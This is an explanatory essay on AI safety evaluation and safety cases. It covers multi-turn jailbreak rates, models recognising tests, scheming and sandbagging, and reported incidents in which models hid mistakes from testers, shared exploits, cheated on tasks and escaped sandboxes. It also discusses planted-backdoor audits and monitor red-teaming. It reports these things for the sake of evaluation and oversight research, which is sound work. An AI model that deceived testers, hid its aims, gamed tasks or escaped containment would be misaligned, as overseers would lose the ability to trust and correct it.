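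Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user. The simulated user responds to what the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is closer to real use than a fixed script, but the result depends on how persistent and how human the simulated user is, and on how long the conversation is. A model with a 1% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones. Two developers who report "multi-turn" failure rates may therefore have measured quite different things.

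An evaluator can't predict how models will withstand multi-turn attacks by applying the same correction to every model's single-prompt results. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with both methods and got different rankings. Some models did much worse when the attacker could adapt over several turns, while others did better. A buyer who chose the model with the best single-prompt score might not have got the one that best withstands a patient attacker.

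### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators worry that a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently as a result, a problem they call evaluation awareness. The test could then underestimate unsafe behaviour, just as an officer would underestimate speeding by measuring only drivers who have slowed down after seeing the police car.

In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research studied scheming, or the pursuit of hidden aims. As a measurable substitute, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained a version of OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the training may not explain the whole drop, because models also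 get better at recognising evaluations. The same drop could appear if the model had become more careful in front of testers without becoming more honest.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, warns that a developer may overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, depending on what the model thinks the evaluator wants. The evidence comes from a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

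Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they inferred that the researchers were testing whether they would respect warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trap. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and the cases that led models to guess wrongly may also have been harder.

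Recognisable tests are common. Williams and colleagues, who also work at OpenAI, gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of the records from real conversations. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but it may not have been doing so during the task. In the tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that it might be in an alignment test 26.8% of the time, compared with never in the tests of ordinary ability.

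A model could recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so that reasoning may understate the problem. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. More elicitation would not necessarily help with such a model.

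Newer models may be making the problem worse. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expects that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Evaluators who reuse a behavioural test therefore can't assume that a newer model's better score means better behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

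### Failures before release

Developers usually publish results for the finished model, shortly before release. By then they have trained it at length, and their staff may have been using it with access to internal computers and code that customers won't have.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff saw when they tried out a model trained for long-running tasks. The existing pre-deployment tests had not captured these failures, and OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows the model through an entire task, and restored limited access. OpenAI attributes the failures to persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. As with an attacker who retries, the risk grows with the number of attempts. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of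 a bad action at each step, a task of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

Training can also reveal things that a test of the final version would miss. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, repeatedly added instructions for its future versions on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. If a developer notices this and trains the model until it stops, the final tests may show no problem, either because the behaviour has gone or because the model has learned to hide it better. Redwood Research calls the second possibility a weakness in arguments that a model is safe. A reviewer would need to have seen the training record to know to look for it, which is one reason evaluators ask for access to internal models.

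Some harm happens before a finished model exists to test. Engadget also reports that OpenAI's models used an internal software repository as a message board to share the exploits that eventually led to the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Evaluating the finished product could not have prevented that hack, which took place during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access.

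OpenAI now tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also monitors internal use. It acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that its researchers' work differs from what customers do.

### A biology test and a biology laboratory

People who worry about biological weapons want to know how much a model helps someone do laboratory work, but developers mostly measure something easier. In the reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined, automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI defends these tests as the only kind that people can easily compare across companies and over time. But a model can correctly answer a question about cell culture and still be unable to help a beginner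 keep the cells alive.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested how access to language models affects people's performance. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of people who completed the whole series, which was 5.2% in the language-model group and 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

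This result does not prove that the models gave no help. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval ranges from the models cutting the completion rate by nearly four-fifths to nearly tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the study would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

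The language-model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of the differences was significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is more likely than not on this analysis, but the interval includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

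The trial ran in the summer of 2025 with the models of that time. Anthropic says that its older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, while its newer ones can handle far more complex scientific tasks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company has tightened its rules on biology accordingly. Although these are a company's statements about its own products, they are a good reason not to apply the trial's result to the models of late 2026.

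A developer can run a question-and-answer benchmark on a new model in a day, while a laboratory trial takes months and may describe models that few people still use by the time the results are published. The two methods work better together. One trial with nine successes cannot establish whether higher benchmark scores go with more success in the laboratory, but trials on several generations of models could. Developers could then use the benchmark to decide when another trial is urgent.

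### Forecasts that came close

The best direct evidence on predictive validity comes from checking forecasts against a model's behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in those replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and treated the rates as forecasts. After the model's release, they counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

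They did this for several models in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7, hardly better than chance. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecaster who only got the order of magnitude right would also achieve a high correlation.

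The method also had clear failures. The results did not support the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis, that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because little had changed for many kinds of misbehaviour. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

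The same AI grader judged both the forecasts and the real conversations. If it misses some kind of deception in both, the forecast will appear accurate. The ChatGPT forecasts also left out business customers and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, although the researchers separately simulated programming work by OpenAI's own staff. Within those limits, the study is strong evidence that a developer can forecast common misbehaviour well enough to inform a release decision, but weak evidence about rare disasters.

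Outsiders can use a version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Starting from WildChat, the public collection of older conversations, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models did worse on the test than in real use, but the ones with better test scores tended to behave better in real use too, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate.

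An incident can also resemble an earlier test result. METR published its finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on 26 June 2026. Kumari reports that in July, during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents became focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. In both cases, models broke a task's rules to get a better result. This is weaker evidence than Williams and colleagues' forecasts, because people can usually find some earlier warning after an incident, and a cheating rate on software tasks does not predict a break-in at another company. But METR's finding gave OpenAI a reason, a few weeks before the incident, to check how well it had sealed off its other tests.

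## How do test results become a justified claim that a model is safe enough?

Testing a model produces refusal rates, red-team reports and forecasts, but someone still has to explain why, taken together, they justify releasing it. Engineers in older industries write this explanation as a safety case. Google DeepMind wrote one to argue that its models can't scheme. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for applying the method to AI, notes that six industries in the UK use it. International standards recommend it for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

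### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Whoever writes the case starts by combining the objective and scope into a top claim that a particular system, used in a specified way by specified people, carries no more than a specified level of risk. No single test could establish such a broad claim, so the writer breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test result, an inspection or an operating record.

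Linking each piece of evidence to its sub-claim requires an assumption, for example that the test questions resemble real ones. A careful author also lists the doubts that would defeat each step if true, which safety engineers call defeaters.

Whoever writes the safety case also has to decide what counts as the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes this as drawing a boundary. Drawing it too narrowly leaves some of the developer's risks unaddressed, while drawing it too widely makes the developer answer for things it can't control. Long adds that the work should start when development does and continue until the system is retired.

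### A chatbot open to the public

Imagine that the hospital wants to open its chatbot to everyone who visits its website. Its top claim might be:

*For the next year, adults can use the chatbot on our website to ask about common medicines in English, and its answers will cause no more than one serious injury.*

The hospital's board chose the limit of one injury after consulting patients. Inside the boundary are the model, its filter, the web page and the staff who read complaints. The visitors and their medicine cabinets are outside it. The rest of the argument might look like this:

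| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely recommends a dangerous dose | Pharmacists find no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions | Visitors ask questions much as the pharmacists did | Visitors misspell drug names or leave out an illness |
| It sends people with an emergency to urgent care | It does so in 500 simulated conversations | Real people describe emergencies as the simulated ones do | It stops doing so late in a long conversation |
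| Its filter stops people from getting help with a poisoning | Testers fail to get past it in a week | Attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers | Somebody publishes a method that works |
| Staff catch and correct dangerous answers | In a drill, they find all ten planted errors within a day | Staffing stays as it was during the drill | Nobody reads complaints at weekends |

The hospital can quantify the first row. It expects visitors to ask 10,000 questions a year in which a wrong dose could seriously hurt someone. With no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent trials, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The hospital also assumes that one in ten people who get a dangerous answer will follow it and suffer a serious injury, while the others will check the packet, ask someone or avoid serious injury by luck.

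10,000 questions × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 serious injury a year

This just meets the board's limit, but it leaves no room for injuries from missed emergencies or poisonings. The hospital would have to narrow the chatbot's use, check more answers by hand or run a larger test. With 6,000 trials and no failures, the figure for wrong doses would fall to 0.5.

The test supplies only the 0.001. The 10,000 comes from a forecast of how people will use the website, and the 0.1 comes from a judgement about how they will behave. If half the people who got a dangerous answer came to serious harm, the estimate would rise to five injuries with the same test results. The 0.001 also depends on the assumption about how visitors phrase their questions. If the chatbot fails on 0.5% of their misspelled and incomplete questions, the estimate rises to five, and with both changes it rises to 25.

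A better score on the dosing test wouldn't justify the other steps either, such as the claims that somebody reads complaints on a Sunday or that one injury a year is acceptable. If the developer replaces the model inside the chatbot, the hospital has to repeat the tests in the first three rows before relying on them again.

The hospital would do better to list its weakest assumptions than to publish a single number for its confidence in the whole argument. If it were 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims, and its doubts about them were independent, it could be 81% sure of all four (0.95⁴). But the doubts probably aren't independent, because a team that misjudges how ordinary people write will get several sub-claims wrong at once. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence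 would give practitioners trustworthy results. The people who proposed these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a comparison with past cases.

### Safety cases for frontier models

The developer of a frontier model can use the same structure to argue that the model won't cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes the general lines of argument. For a weaker model, the developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause one. For a more dangerous model, the developer can argue that safeguards hold or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. This last claim is the hardest to support, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

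The UK AI Security Institute helped write a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Someone using the template lists the ways the model could contribute to an attack, derives practical tasks from each, specifies how testers will run them, and connects the results to the overall claim. Because each step is visible, a critic can accept that a model failed every task and still object that the list omits a kind of attack. The institute's researchers have also worked on sketches of arguments for models that are capable enough to be dangerous, where the developer relies on monitoring or on the model's honesty. These sketches describe the evidence a developer would still have to gather.

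Researchers at the University of York, which has a long-established group of safety engineers, are less satisfied with how the AI field has adopted safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find significant limitations in existing safety cases for AI alignment and want to rebuild them on established safety engineering. Long doubts that this will be enough, because applying the established methods to a highly capable AI system quickly raises unsolved scientific problems. For example, a railway signal stays where engineers put it, but a model that escapes its test environment has also crossed the system boundary its developer drew in the safety case.

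OpenAI had that problem in September 2026, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever scores well on the tasks a model attempts. That can include cheating. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

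The guidelines ask developers to do the following, among other things:

- penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, and track whether they recognise tests
- have models attack the sandboxes, or sealed environments, that contain them, so that engineers can close the gaps
- keep records of what models do in a form that nobody can alter
- pause a run automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert

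These points come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese-language report. ITHome adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take it seriously, but could also encourage them to make it look better than it is.

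The proposal covers training but not deployment, inside or outside the company. It is narrower than a safety case for a product, but it covers a period that tests of the finished model miss. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers.

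A safety case needs an argument that the safeguards are enough, as well as a list of them. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not affect any computer outside its sandbox. Whoever makes that claim would then have to explain why the sandbox, monitoring and alerts are enough for this particular model, and how much risk remains. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls OpenAI's guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

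A later project supplies some of the missing structure. Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI engaged in November, will assess whether models could covertly work against the company. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These would work well as sub-claims because somebody could find evidence against each.

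In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes using safety cases as the main brake on AI development. He worries about plans that block only dangerous deployments, because thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never deployed the model. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this objection by starting with training. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to let work continue, and he expects many dangerous models to get "a stamp of approval".

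If no compelling case is possible, a strict reviewer would refuse approval, and the brake would work. Westover's prediction therefore depends on reviewers giving in, as they did in the best-known failure of a safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate.

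In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and about 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among the unfinished ones. When BAE handed over the work in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete and did not disclose how much was left. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

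The people involved also hardly expected to find anything. They assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. But as with the waterworks controller, 30 years without a disaster were weak evidence of safety. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that earlier incidents should have been treated as warnings, and that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss. In a speech to an oil and gas conference, published as Judiciary UK's *Piper 25*, Haddon-Cave later said that budget cuts and a major reorganisation had distracted the ministry in the years before the crash.

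Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite the Nimrod crash. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. It describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. That goes further than Haddon-Cave, who concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the crash. Although he reached it in hindsight, his conclusion is believable because the hazard had already been listed and only needed to be fully assessed.

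Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind their authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), but rejected this one. A new name would not have made QinetiQ read the reports, but it might have made an unfinished list of hazards look less like a success.

### Authors who look for confirmation

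The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was safe before they began. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) argues that safety cases encourage this. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The bias can spread to the regulator, who reads the argument and starts to think along the same lines instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

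In the hospital's case, an author's bias could affect the result without anyone falsifying anything. The pharmacists might write 3,000 clear questions because they write clearly. If the chatbot gives two dangerous answers, the team might decide that neither would have hurt anyone and record no failures. Counting both as failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.21%, which would roughly double the estimated injuries and push them over the board's limit.

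Some safety engineers think Leveson exaggerates. Ladkin (2014) asked on the System Safety mailing list why civil aviation's approval engineers don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to the same list, a safety engineer reports that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that he sees no systematic bias where regulators require safety cases. These are experienced people's impressions, but an engineer who shared the bias might not notice it.

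Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take a middle position on safety cases. They reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also point out that researchers have not established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. Leveson's alternatives therefore need much the same proof as the safety cases she criticises.

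Writing the argument before seeing the results helps protect against the bias. The hospital would fix the 3,000 questions, the definition of a dangerous answer and the highest acceptable failure rate before running the test. The team couldn't decide afterwards that two bad answers didn't count. It could still choose easy questions, so it should ask someone outside the team to write some of them.

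The safety case should also record evidence against its claim, including abandoned tests, complaints from earlier trials and doubts the authors could not resolve. For each one, the authors should either explain why they still believe the claim or narrow it. If the first page of the Nimrod safety case had given the number of open hazards, a reader would have known to ask about them.

The other common reply to Leveson is independent challenge, which means giving someone with enough time and access, and no stake in the release, the job of defeating the argument. Appointing that person is not enough, because the Nimrod had an adviser who was independent only in name. The challenger has to read the evidence, and whoever wrote the argument has to answer the objections before work goes ahead.

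OpenAI's guidelines provide for recorded dissent and for "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and work out why. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously. Under the new guidelines, the safety case should include both such a warning and the executives' reply, and a manager with a veto would have to read them before the run continued.

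## Who should check the evaluation method, and how?

Whoever challenges a safety case has to examine the tests behind it as well as the argument. Suppose the hospital asks a second team to put the same 3,000 dosing questions to its chatbot. The team may confirm the score, but it still won't know whether the questions resemble what patients ask or whether the pharmacists marked the answers correctly. To check the test, somebody has to examine the questions, the marking and the pass mark, preferably before knowing how the chatbot did.

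In 2025, METR reviewed for OpenAI the method behind the company's dangerous-capability experiments on its gpt-oss models. That October, it published its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal mistakes. After Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious. Finding the four again was a useful check, because a scan that missed them would have been faulty, but it was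 an easy one, since Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

### Five checks and the errors they catch

| Check | What the hospital would do | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the protocol and pass mark first | Announce that one dangerous answer in 3,000 is a fail | Moving the pass mark after a bad result | A test that was too easy from the start |
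| Expert review of the items | Ask outside pharmacists to read the questions and a sample of the marking | Wrong answer keys and irrelevant questions | Software faults |
| Replication by a second laboratory | Have another team run the test from the written instructions | Bugs and undocumented settings | A flaw in the questions themselves |
| Comparison across institutes | Compare results with hospitals that test the same chatbot in their own way | Results that depend on one team's choices | A mistake that every team makes |
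| Planted faults | Run the test on a chatbot that somebody has altered to give wrong doses | A test that passes faulty models | Faults unlike the planted ones |

A pass mark is only useful if some result would fall short of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic for not saying, even roughly, how often or in what way Claude Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave to suggest that it had dangerous goals. Without that standard, Anthropic could dismiss each case of bad behaviour as too minor to count.

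Expert reviewers can ask whether the evidence bears on the claim. In an earlier report, Anthropic cited a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards) as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely any evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. Reviewers also need to check the grader. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends comparing AI graders' decisions with those of human experts, and having measurement specialists and subject experts design evaluations together.

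Other laboratories can replicate an evaluation only if the first one wrote down what it did. METR found 5 attempts that involved cheating when it measured Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 when it measured Opus 4.6, but between the two measurements it had changed its software, and it looked for cheating in a slightly different way. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 does cheat more, and results on another set of tasks also suggested this, but it does not call either comparison rigorous.

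In 2025, government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested the same AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattack skills. They did this mainly to compare and improve testing methods across countries, not to rank the models. When two institutes disagree, they can change one setting at a time until they find the cause. Agreement is less informative if they share software or a grader. For example, if both use an AI grader that passes any dangerous answer with a warning attached, both will report the same reassuring score.

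### Planting a fault to see whether the test finds it

A planted-fault test gives evaluators a case where they know the right answer, which they otherwise lack. Anthropic researchers published the best-known example in March 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts, while the other three also had its weights and training data.

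Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams is a small sample. If all four had had the same chance of success, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%. The exercise shows that skilled people with good access can find a hidden objective, and the fourth team's failure suggests that access matters.

The planted objective may also have been too easy to find. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR was not surprised that human and AI auditors could catch behaviour so broad, common and easily triggered, especially with access to the training data. A model that behaved badly once in a million conversations would be a much harder test. METR thinks such exercises tell us little about whether Anthropic would catch subtle or rare misalignment. This seems right about the published experiments, but researchers can address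 the limitation by planting subtler faults and reporting how the success rate falls.

A detection rate would make a clean result much easier to interpret. Suppose 10 in 100 models have some dangerous fault and the test passes every sound model.

| Faulty models the test finds | Faulty models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 of 10 | 1 in 91, or 1.1% |
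| 50% | 5 of 10 | 5 in 95, or 5.3% |
| 20% | 8 of 10 | 8 in 98, or 8.2% |

The chance was 10% before the test. A clean result from the weakest test barely lowers it, although the report would look the same as a clean report from the strongest test.

Evaluators should also include sound models without telling the testers which are which. If a test flags nine of the ten faulty models and 18 of the 90 sound ones, two-thirds of the models it flags are sound. A developer that gets many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

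The same method works for capability tests. An evaluator can train a capable model to fail at hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password, then ask a team without the password to find out what the model can do. If the team reports that the model can't hack, their elicitation was too weak.

A fault planted to test an evaluation has to resemble the one people fear. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors, the programs that watch for misbehaviour, on METR's own collection of examples. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR later tested such systems more directly. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and later that year staff from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring. METR says both exercises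 found new vulnerabilities. The exercises show that someone could get past the monitors, but they don't measure how often the monitors catch misbehaviour.

### What a report has to contain

Most readers of a safety report can't rerun the tests, so they need enough detail to find the weak points. STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities:

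- which threat the test represents
- how the evaluators built and graded it
- how hard they tried to elicit the capability
- how the model scored, and how human experts or novices did on the same test
- how the results affected the developer's decision

In its January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST asks evaluators to state their objective, document their settings and report uncertainty. A companion NIST paper on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from its expected accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. People often call both "accuracy".

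Suppose the hospital's chatbot gets 270 out of 300 questions right, and gives the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those 300 questions is exactly 90%. If they are a random sample of the questions patients ask, 90% is also an estimate of its accuracy on all such questions, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 87% to 93%. If a report gives only "90%", the reader can't tell whether the hospital is describing the chatbot's accuracy on the 300 test questions or on patients' questions in general.

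Many publications omit this kind of information. In the reviews discussed earlier, most benchmarks lacked uncertainty estimates, and most safety benchmarks lacked a statement of the risks they didn't cover. Those reviews examined the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they don't show how well developers' own reports provide this information.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, it twice adjusted its conclusions using information that an outsider with only the report would not have had. In the report, Anthropic mentioned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that evaluators would miss it. Anthropic said it had not elicited the model's full ability, but did not give the score. METR asked, learned that the score was low, and dropped its objection. Anthropic also told METR privately that another experiment, on carrying out hidden side tasks, had methodological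 problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but came to expect more uncaught mistakes elsewhere in the report.

A report should also explain how its evidence combines. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four sub-claims, each of which calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A strong conclusion can follow from weaker pieces of evidence if they are independent. If each of the four were three times as likely to turn up with a sound model as with a misaligned one, together they would cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 81 (3⁴). But if all four depended on the same false assumption, such as that the model can't hide its aims from testers, they might barely reduce the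 odds. A reviewer should therefore check which assumptions the sub-claims share.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026, are the best-documented case of an outsider checking an AI developer's safety argument. The first two dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. In the detailed reviews, METR asks of each major claim whether Anthropic has given enough information, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees, so it can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

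| Review | What METR agreed with | What it disputed | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk is low | That the model would reveal bad aims in its written reasoning | Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk is "very low but not negligible" | That the tests would expose hidden aims | Five redacted passages and private correspondence |
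| May 2026, automated research | The risk is very low | That a staff survey was enough to show it | Details of how Anthropic questioned its staff again |
| November 2026, automated research | Catastrophic risk was low | That the models had not reached an early warning threshold | Some of METR's main findings |

The most useful result of the first review was a factual correction. Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that this had not happened. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts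 of the report.

METR still thought the final version's claims were too strong. A model might learn, without any visible reasoning, to avoid writing about bad aims or to recognise a test. METR didn't think this created much risk with Opus 4, because the model's abilities were limited.

METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models' effective compute had grown. It also wanted to compare the checklist answers with private employee interviews, but had completed only one when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, though one interview would not reveal many discrepancies. METR did see the unredacted report and considered the redactions reasonable.

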